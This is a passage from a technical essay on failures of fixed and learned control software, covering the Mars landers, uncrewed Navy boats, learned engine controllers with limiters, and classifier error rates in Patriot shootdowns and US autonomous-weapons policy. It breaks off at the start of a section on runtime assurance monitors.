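NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory concluded in the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had most probably shut down too early. The suspected fault was in fixed code, and no learned model was involved.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or their thrust could tip the lander over, so the code stopped them as soon as any one sensor signaled contact. The sensors tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 m up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute.

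The code read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as contact. In simplified form, the contact flag for one leg was

$$L_t = L_{t-1} \lor (s_t \land s_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the current reading, $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". Because the old value $L_{t-1}$ is on the right-hand side, the flag could turn on but never off. The code stopped the engines when a leg's flag was set, its sensor had passed a health test, and the radar had reported an altitude of 40 m. JPL reconstructed how these conditions could all come true in mid-air:

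1. The legs unfold, and a false signal sets a flag. The engines are unaffected, because the lander is still far above 40 m.
2. The false signal ends, but the flag stays set.
3. At 40 m, the code runs the health test, which rejects any sensor that is reporting contact. All three sensors now correctly report no contact, so they pass.
4. The code finds a set flag, a healthy sensor and the right altitude, and shuts down the engines.

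The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres a second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second, instead of the planned 2.4.

When engineers tried the health test on a sensor that was permanently stuck on, the code correctly ignored the sensor. But a sensor that was wrong for a fortieth of a second, a much smaller fault, passed the test.

A false signal set the flag only if it covered two readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds was too short to do so, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two. Between those lengths, it depended on when the signal began, so a 12-millisecond signal would set the flag about one time in five. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber. The tests produced six signals lasting between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and by JPL's analysis three of them would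 have set a flag. Each test produced at least one of those three, which in flight would have shut the engine down early.

The repair was a single line that cleared the flag before each check, which reduces the formula to $L_t = s_t \land s_{t-1}$. An early requirement not to use the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground would have had the same effect, but nobody copied it into the software requirements, so nobody tested it. In June 1998 engineers had unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but a wiring error kept the sensor signals from reaching the code. They fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. An engineer found the flaw while testing the next lander, after pressing the "touchdown" button too early, letting go, and being surprised to see the engines stop later.

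The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation is probable but unconfirmed. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, describes the evidence as compelling but, without flight data to confirm it, does not rule out other causes.

### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016, again with no learned model involved. This time the lander sent data almost to the end, so the cause is much better established. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, traced the loss to fixed code, a wrongly set sensor and unrealistic simulations of the parachute.

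An inertial unit measured how fast the lander was turning, and the code added up these measurements to estimate which way it was pointing. When the parachute filled, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the code used the highest measurable rate as a constant turning rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and had the lander almost upside down.

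The developers believed that the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees a second, for example, that would add an error of about 2 degrees, whereas an error of 165 degrees would take more than a second to build up. When the unit was delivered, nobody had measured how long the flag stayed set. According to Tolker-Nielsen, the landing would probably have succeeded if it had been 15 milliseconds.

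A running sum has a memory, much like a latch. The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees, but the error stayed in the sum because the code did not correct it with any other measurement. The code then used the wrong direction to convert the radar's distance to the ground, $r$, into an altitude:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimated tilt from the vertical. With a distance of 3.7 km and a tilt of 165 degrees, the altitude is −3.6 km. The remaining steps followed from this value.

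| Seconds after parachute release | Step | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Front heat shield drops off | Timer |
| 56 | Radar switches on | Timer |
| 83 | Code starts to use the radar despite a failed check | Time-out |
| 86 | Parachute and back shell separate | Estimated altitude below a limit |
| 88 | Thrusters start | Separation complete |
| 91 | Thrusters stop | Estimated energy below a limit |
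| 125 | Impact at about 150 metres a second | |

The thrusters should have run for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The code stopped them when the lander's energy, a combination of height and speed, fell below a limit. Per kilogram, this energy is normally

$$E = gh + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

where $g$ is Mars's gravity, 3.7 metres per second squared. At an altitude of −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules. The lander would have had to fall at more than 160 metres a second for the total to reach zero, which is faster than it was falling when it crashed. No realistic speed reading could have kept the thrusters on.

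The software had detected the problem. It compared the radar with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than 5 seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a radar error, but since landing without the radar was impossible, they had the code use it anyway after the time-out. The software on ispace's lunar lander instead rejected its altimeter's readings. Both altimeters were right, and both teams of engineers had planned for a faulty altimeter but not for a faulty internal estimate.

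Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple plausibility checks: altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. These checks would have caught the error, but the code would also have needed a fallback. Keeping the parachute on would not have been enough, because the lander needed its thrusters for a soft landing. The inquiry found that the radar could have supplied the missing tilt value, and that a backup mode using it might have landed the craft safely.

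Plausibility checks would miss a learned altitude estimate that was wrong but looked normal, such as a steady 400 m from a neural network that processes camera images. Only a comparison with another sensor, or with the expected timeline of the descent, could reveal the error.

### The towing accident of 23 June 2025

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test at Channel Islands Harbor in California, an uncrewed boat capsized the boat towing it. The towboat's captain went into the water and escaped without serious injury. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

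Katrina Manson gives more detail in *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat's engine was in neutral, and its autonomy software, made by L3Harris, was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock on autonomy mode. The mode came on and activated a rule to keep the boat 80 m away from all other objects, including the towboat.

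If the towline was, say, 20 m long, no manoeuvre could have satisfied that rule, because the boat dragged the towboat along with it and the distance between them stayed too short. This fits Manson's description of the boat speeding off, then alternately accelerating and slowing as it crossed back and forth in front of the towboat. It does not explain why the boat later turned round and headed at speed for the capsized towboat, which Manson says remains unclear. Another captain steered into the boat's path to protect the man in the water.

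Reuters reported in August 2025 that a mixture of software failures and human error caused both this accident and a collision in July. Its source was one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter.

| | Navy | Reuters' source | Manson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Not stated | Yes | Yes, by an operator on the dock |
| Software failure | Not stated | Yes | Not identified, but autonomy mode "somehow" turned on |
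| Mechanism | A stray command turned on the engine | Poor communication between the boat's own systems and the autonomy software | A disabled safety lock, then the 80 m rule |

The accounts are compatible. A safety lock is an interlock, so disabling it should only permit autonomy mode, not start it. Either someone sent a second command, or a request for autonomy was already waiting in the software and took effect as soon as the lock was disabled. The second possibility would resemble Mars Polar Lander, where the shutdown occurred once the last of its conditions was met. It would also be consistent with the software failure that Reuters' source described, but no public account establishes which happened.

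L3Harris defended the safety of its software and said the operator did not work for the company. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both changes address the operator's mistake. As a further safeguard, the code could refuse autonomy mode while the boat is under tow, whatever the lock's setting.

None of the three accounts mentions a learned component. The 80 m rule looks like fixed code, but the public record does not show how the boat measured its distance from other objects or whether a learned model was involved.

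### When stopping the engine is safe

Neutral was the safe state for the boat under tow, but it had created a hazard a month earlier, in May 2025, when the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 uncrewed boats off California. More than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and idled, as their fail-safe required. They drifted among the other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them in overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

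The boats used Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril. According to a Wall Street Journal excerpt reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely.

Anduril replied in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot", but that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and had been taken out of context, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* quotes the company as calling such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". This is a fair defence of testing, since it is much better to find out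 in an exercise than in combat that a dozen boats can stop at once. But the failure rate is little guide to how dangerous a particular failure is, and the sailors had warned about danger to people during the test itself. It is not publicly known whether a learned component produced any of the inputs that the boats rejected.

These boats shared software, as Waymo's cars do, so a single problem could stop many at once, and there were not enough towboats to collect them quickly. The fail-safe might have been a sensible choice for a single boat, which would need only one tow.

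A stopped boat is an obstacle to other boats. In the July collision, an uncrewed boat built by Saronic had stalled and was drifting while Navy staff tried to diagnose a software fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of a second uncrewed boat, built by BlackSea, approaching at high speed, hitting the first and riding over its foredeck. With its engine off, the stalled boat could not move out of the way.

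Whether "engine off" is safe depends on what happens to the vehicle without thrust until help arrives or the engine restarts. A boat in a current of half a metre a second drifts 3.6 km in two hours. That is harmless in open water but not near a breakwater or a shipping lane. For a lander, the answer changes within seconds. If its engines stop at height $h$ while it is descending at speed $v$, it hits the ground at

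$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 + 2gh}$$

No single default setting for the engines would have been safe throughout Mars Polar Lander's landing. At 40 m above the ground, with the lander still descending at 13 metres a second, a shutdown was fatal. At 1 m, with the lander at its planned touchdown speed of 2.4 metres a second, a shutdown would raise the impact speed only to about 3.6 metres a second. Just after touchdown, leaving the engines on was more dangerous than shutting them down.

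The code therefore has to estimate which situation the vehicle is in. The example boat's code treats neutral as safe everywhere. If its developers added a second option, such as holding position against the current, the code would have to choose between the two using a position estimate and perhaps the same detector whose output had caused the stop.

### Learned engine controllers

The cases so far are failures of fixed code or ones in which the role of learning is unknown. Researchers have also put neural networks inside the engine control. A rocket engine is a natural candidate because its valves, pumps and combustion all affect one another, particularly while the thrust is changing. Many engines handle such changes in open loop, meaning the valves follow a prepared schedule regardless of what the sensors measure.

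*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Transient Control of Liquid Rocket Engines* (Waxenegger-Wilfing, Dresia and colleagues, 2020), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), studies controllers that learn by trial and error. Training gradually adjusts the controller's network to increase a reward given for good results. *Machine Learning Methods for the Design and Operation of Liquid Rocket Engines* (2021) describes the same approach for LUMEN, an experimental DLR engine that burns liquefied natural gas with liquid oxygen. LUMEN produces about 25 kilonewtons of thrust and has several fast, precise valves for the network to control.

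The network had to bring the combustion chamber pressure and the mixture of oxygen and fuel to their target values quickly and without overshooting, while keeping temperatures and other quantities within safe limits. In simulation, it took less than 2 seconds to raise the pressure from 60 to 80 bar, and less than 2 seconds to lower it from 80 to 40 bar. It was compared with a simple schedule that moved the valves steadily to their new positions over half a second, but the engine took much longer to settle under that schedule than under the network.

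This result covers ordinary changes of thrust, and the schedule was a weak baseline because it did not use measurements. A conventional feedback controller would have been a harder test. The result also does not show how the network would respond to a stuck valve or a faulty pressure sensor. Training rewarded the network for staying within the engine's limits, but a reward only makes violations less likely in the conditions covered by training. It cannot guarantee that the network will stay within those limits, so engineers usually need to place fixed limiters between the network and the engine.

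### What a fixed limiter can and cannot bound

Gas turbines, such as jet engines, show the usual arrangement. Several fixed rules each calculate how much fuel the engine can safely take, and the controller picks the lowest value, subject to a minimum. With a network in place of the normal thrust controller, the fuel flow would be

$$w = \max\bigl(w_{\min},\; \min(w_{\text{net}},\, w_{\text{speed}},\, w_{\text{temp}})\bigr)$$

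where $w_{\text{net}}$ is the network's request, $w_{\text{speed}}$ and $w_{\text{temp}}$ are the highest flows that keep shaft speed and temperature within limits, and $w_{\min}$ is the flow needed to keep the flame alight. Suppose the network requests 1.4 kg a second, the speed rule allows 1.3, the temperature rule allows 1.1 and the minimum is 0.3. The engine gets 1.1. If the network's output drops to zero, the engine gets 0.3 and keeps running. Even a badly wrong output therefore cannot overheat the engine or put out the flame, as long as the rules and their measurements are right.

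Limiting each command separately can still allow dangerous combinations. Suppose a rocket engine's limiter lets the oxygen and fuel flows each vary by 20% from their intended values. With oxygen at 120% and fuel at 80%, the ratio of oxygen to fuel is 1.5 times what it should be, although both flows are within their limits. The wrong mixture can burn hot enough to damage the engine, so the limiter has to check the ratio as well.

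Limiters can also expose the network to new conditions. If it was trained without them, it has learned that commanding a valve to open further always raises the pressure. This is no longer true when a limiter holds the valve still, and the network's inputs may then drift away from its training data. Developers can reduce this problem by including the limiters in the training simulation.

The most serious gap in the limiter's protection is that it doesn't cover the shutdown command. A deliberate shutdown has to bypass the minimum fuel flow, or the engine could never stop, so the command usually comes from the sequence code, outside the limiter, as it did on both Mars landers. If a learned model supplies the value that triggers a shutdown, a limiter on the fuel flow gives no protection, and the trigger needs its own safeguards.

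### Virtual sensors

Limiters depend on some quantities that are hard to measure. For example, the hottest part of a turbine would soon destroy an ordinary temperature probe. A virtual sensor estimates such a quantity from others that are easier to measure, such as shaft speed, pressures and the temperature further downstream. The helicopter weight estimator with its validity flag is a virtual sensor. Engineers can train a virtual sensor on data from a test stand, where the engine carries instruments that it will not have in service.

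The relationship between the measured and unmeasured quantities can change as an engine ages, which is called concept shift. For example, a worn engine may run hotter inside than a new one with the same readings. Because those readings can look ordinary, a check for unfamiliar inputs may not detect the shift.

If the estimate is wrong, a limiter that uses it acts at the wrong temperature. Suppose the temperature limit is 1,000 °C and the virtual sensor reads 40 degrees too low on a worn engine. When the true temperature reaches 1,000 °C, the sensor reads 960 °C, and the limiter allows more fuel. It starts to hold fuel back only at a true temperature of 1,040 °C, so the engine overheats even though the limiter is working as designed.

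If engineers know that the error never exceeds 40 degrees, they can set the limiter to 960. This protects the worn engine but loses some thrust on every engine whose sensor is accurate. A direct measurement downstream can provide a second, cruder limit that does not depend on the network. When the virtual sensor's validity flag is false, the code can switch to that limit, which allows less power. On a ship, this may only slow the voyage, but for a helicopter hovering with a heavy load, a sudden cut in available power can be as dangerous as the overheating the limit is meant to prevent.

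## Classifier outputs and firing decisions in weapons

Firing a missile, like shutting down a lander's engines, is hard to reverse. The code that permits the shot often relies on a label, such as "hostile missile", that software has assigned to an object too far away for anyone to see. Some weapons use a learned component to produce the label, while others, including those in two well-documented accidents of 2003, use fixed rules.

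### From score to label to engagement

Suppose an air-defence battery has a radar that follows moving objects, called tracks. A neural network gives each track a score between 0 and 1 for being a hostile missile, based on its speed, height and direction. Fixed code labels the track hostile if the score is at least 0.8, then checks several interlocks before it permits an engagement (an attack on the target). The track must be inside the defended area and outside the corridors reserved for friendly aircraft, and it must have failed to answer a coded radio challenge. These interlocks can block an engagement but cannot correct a wrong label.

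The US Army's Patriot missile system has a similar chain. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen at the control station, and the system exchanges coded identification friend or foe (IFF) signals with friendly aircraft. In the imaginary battery, the crew would see the same icon for a track that scored 0.81 as for one that scored 0.99, unless the designers also displayed the score.

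US policy sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. The definitions below come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and the nicknames come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

| Category | What the operator does | Nickname |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or specific group of targets | Human in the loop |
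| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an engagement that the weapon has begun | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets | Human out of the loop |

A learned component can influence the choice in all three. Even in a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find potential targets, rank them and point them out to the operator, so the operator may be choosing from a list that a classifier produced.

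### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the battery's radar follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. The classifier correctly labels 99% of the hostile tracks (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 1% of the others as hostile (its false-positive rate). On average it raises 9.9 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

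$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile.

If unusual conditions raise the false-positive rate to 5%, there are about 500 false alarms and only 2% of alarms are real. The classifier still detects hostile tracks as often as before and labels 95% of all tracks correctly. But at one minute per alarm, the crew would need eight and a half hours to check every alarm, instead of under two hours.

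A low base rate can make even a well-calibrated score misleading. Developers often train and test on roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, because a realistic mix would contain too few hostile ones. If a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated on such a set, there are 99 hostile tracks with that score for every harmless one. In the example airspace, harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so the odds that a track with the same score is hostile fall to 99 to 999, or a 9% chance. Developers could correct the score for this change in class proportions, known as label shift, if they knew the base rate, but in a war it can change within hours.

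Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets. The table gives invented but plausible figures for the same 10,000 tracks. The last column shows the results if unusual conditions multiply the false-positive rate by five at every threshold.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks missed, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Same share in unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
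| 0.80 | 0.1 | 100 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | 49% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 89% | 62% |

No threshold is right for every situation. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, as in a mass attack, 92% of alarms would be real even at a threshold of 0.80, and a crew that hesitated over each one might not survive. A threshold chosen for a mass attack is dangerous when nearly all the aircraft are friendly.

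Adding an independent check is a much easier way to raise the share of correct engagements than improving the classifier. Suppose all the harmless tracks are friendly aircraft, 99% of them answer the radio challenge correctly, and no missile can. If the battery fires only at tracks that the classifier labels hostile and that do not answer, one false alarm remains and 91% of the engagements are correct. If only 90% of friendly aircraft answer, ten false alarms remain and 50% of the engagements are correct.

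### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in the 30-day campaign. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

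Two losses in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie, although many of those flights never came near a battery. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because there were so few enemy missiles. The Board noted that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very improbable failures could cause a shootdown.

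The public accounts attribute neither loss to a learned model. For the first, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) documents fixed classification rules, a faulty transponder, and human decisions about training, routes and equipment. A British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when its flight profile met the criteria that Patriot's computer used for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

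The battery then challenged the aircraft and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although they would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power. Patriot's rules treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile. A broken transponder or missing codes would also result in no answer, so this input had the same flaw as a range reading that could mean either "open water" or "no measurement".

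A person made the final decision. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. They also had little to check the symbol against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery.

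American and British investigators emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which traced the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame". The British account explains more, because a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown and tighter criteria probably would have too. The loss came from a harmful combination, as in the Cruise and Uber crashes.

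The second loss came on 2 April, when two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to its aircraft carrier, according to The Register (2004). Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Much less is publicly known about this loss than about the first, and the Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

The Board did find that Patriot's design was poorly matched to the war. The system operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack, but the base rate of enemy missiles in Iraq was tiny. The encrypted IFF mode performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry's reviewer asked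 for an IFF check with a ground station after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures would give the aircrew the equivalent of a validity flag for their transponder.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules on such errors are in Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this by deciding when and where to activate a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

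The central term, "unintended engagement", means using force against people or objects that the commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to cover most off-nominal conditions. Possible causes include decoys, jamming, enemy countermeasures and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. A developer therefore cannot excuse a wrong target by saying that the enemy behaved unexpectedly. But the directive requires only that the risk be acceptable, because eliminating it would require a weapon that never fires.

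Several requirements deal with testing and limits:

- Tests must be realistic and must include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.
- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- After initial operational testing, any further change needs appropriate new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states, and some changes may require them to test the whole system again.
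- The armed services must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of a change that would trigger retesting. Retesting would catch the kind of problem behind Waymo's school-bus recall, in which a new prediction method was combined with an old rule, provided the testers thought to include the right situation.

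The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This is sensible, since an enemy who discovers a weakness will exploit it until developers correct it. But quick reprogramming conflicts with careful retesting. A model retrained overnight against a new decoy may be worse at recognising friendly vehicles, and testing for that thoroughly takes time.

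An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt. The exemption covers only the senior review, so the testing rules still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

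The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the official in charge of research and engineering to set minimum standards of reliability and to oversee "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. Tests must show that the AI elements are robust "according to design requirements", and the Pentagon's chief AI officer issues guidance on how to test them. The difference in wording reflects the lack of a full specification for a classifier's task.

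### The policy in 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it and required annual reviews after that to keep pace with AI. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

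The order came during a wider loosening of restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department in January to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was referring to large general-purpose models, which the Pentagon is not publicly known to use inside any autonomous weapon. A small classifier trained to recognise one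 type of missile could be more reliable than those models, or less.

Some in Congress want firmer rules. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law, while also setting a policy of "maximizing autonomy". In a letter published by his office, Senator Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied whether an enemy might deliberately provoke such an incident to turn allies against American bases. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, notes that the letter also covers targeting recommendations from decision-support software. Such software can influence an engagement without being an autonomous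 weapon under the present definitions.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is trying to field these systems faster. In November 2025 the Army chose Anduril's Lattice, the software that also ran the uncrewed boats that idled off California, to control fire against drones (OECD, *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations*). A year later Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). In December an internal memo set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Quicker approval leaves less time to find out how a classifier behaves in a new place, though it doesn't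 have to mean weaker testing.

### Unfamiliar terrain and decoys

Armed forces publish very little about how often automated target recognition fails in unfamiliar terrain or against decoys, but civilian research on ordinary images gives some indication. In a weapon, the collapse in performance that Levy Birkental and colleagues measured in fog would mean missed targets. The confidence checks that let through most of Li and colleagues' unfamiliar images could mean false targets. A military system that combines radar, infrared and other sensors may do better, but there is no public way to tell by how much.

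The main effect of new terrain is to raise the false-positive rate, as in the example, where it rises from 1% to 5%. Rocks, farm machinery or wrecks that were absent from the training data may resemble targets, and a stricter threshold removes some of these false positives.

A stricter threshold is much less useful against decoys, because their makers design them to score highly. Suppose the enemy adds 40 decoys to the 10,000 tracks, and they score the same as real targets. At the strictest threshold in the table, the classifier raises 8 correct alarms, 1 ordinary false alarm and 32 alarms for decoys. The share of real alarms falls from 89% to about 20%. Raising the threshold again would remove real targets and decoys in the same proportion. Only another kind of information, such as heat, radio emissions or movement over several hours, can tell them apart.

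Shooting at a decoy in an empty field wastes a missile, but the result is far worse if the decoy is beside a house, where the strike could kill people. An enemy who has worked out what the classifier responds to can choose where to place the decoy.

### The dispute over reliability

Opponents of autonomous weapons have ethical, legal and technical objections. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to concerns about law, accountability and security. About 30 countries and 165 organisations have called for a ban, citing operational risk among other reasons. On reliability, critics argue that nobody can test for the distribution shift a battlefield will bring.

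For 99% of alarms to be real in the example airspace, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need around 300,000 harmless tracks with no false alarms. Simulation can supply that many, but the result holds only for the mix of situations the testers simulated, and in a war the enemy chooses some of the inputs after testing ends. Civil regulators can restrict an aircraft or a car to the conditions in which its makers tested it, but an army cannot count on fighting in the conditions in which its weapons were tested.

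Proponents answer that a weapon can be safe enough even if its classifier receives unfamiliar inputs, because fixed limits keep the number of wrong engagements small. If $N$ is the number of harmless objects within reach while the weapon is active, and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the expected number of wrong engagements is at most $N f$. Suppose a commander restricts a weapon to a small area for half an hour, with 20 harmless objects inside. The bound is then 0.2 wrong engagements at a false-positive rate of 1% and 1 at 5%, compared with about 100 and 500 for the 10,000 tracks in the earlier example. A weapon that carries four missiles also cannot make more than four mistakes, even if the classifier labels everything hostile.

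This is a good argument for limits on area, time and ammunition, which don't rely on the classifier. An area limit does depend on the weapon's navigation, and a navigation filter can drift by tens of metres without rejecting a single reading. A limit on target type is much weaker protection. A rule that permits attacks only on tanks depends on the label "tank", so it fails whenever the label is wrong. Patriot's self-defence rule was of this type. It allowed the crew to fire at anti-radiation missiles, and the computer had labelled the Tornado as one.

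Area limits also work only if harmless objects stay out of the area. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, and whoever wrote them had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries. A commander may know about nearly everything within reach at sea or above a base with closed airspace, but in a town $N$ is large and changes every minute. The critics' claim that testing cannot settle the matter is therefore much stronger for land warfare among civilians than for defending a ship against missiles. The directive's exemptions for local defence roughly match this distinction.

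Proponents' other main argument is that people make mistakes too. The US government maintains that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Human operators have a poor record in places, and The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* collects cases. In the 2003 campaign, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. Distribution shift also affects people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained for a different mix of threats from the one they met.

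In most current designs, the classifier and the operator work together, and the result depends on whether the operator has information the classifier lacks. In the first example, about 10 of the 110 alarms are real. If the operator trusts the screen and approves 95% of all alarms, the share of real alarms among those approved stays at 9%. An operator with a separate source of information, who approves 95% of the real alarms but only 10% of the false ones, raises that share to 48%.

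The understanding between the United States and China leaves the same question open. After a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The Patriot crew of March 2003 would have met a literal reading of the condition, because they were involved in the decision, even though they had one minute to make it and almost nothing to go on except the symbol on their screen.

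## Monitors, safety filters and backup controllers

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was supposed to catch the computer's mistakes. Runtime assurance gives this job to code. A trusted monitor overrides or replaces an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, when the vehicle is about to become unsafe. Code can react much faster than a crew, but like the crew, it needs good information and enough time for its intervention to work.

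### How runtime assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, place the safety mechanism between the controller and the vehicle. At each time step, the system goes through the same sequence:

1. The primary controller, which nobody has fully verified, receives the vehicle's state (its position, speed and so on) and requests a command.
2. The monitor checks whether the vehicle would still be safe after carrying out that command.
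3. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
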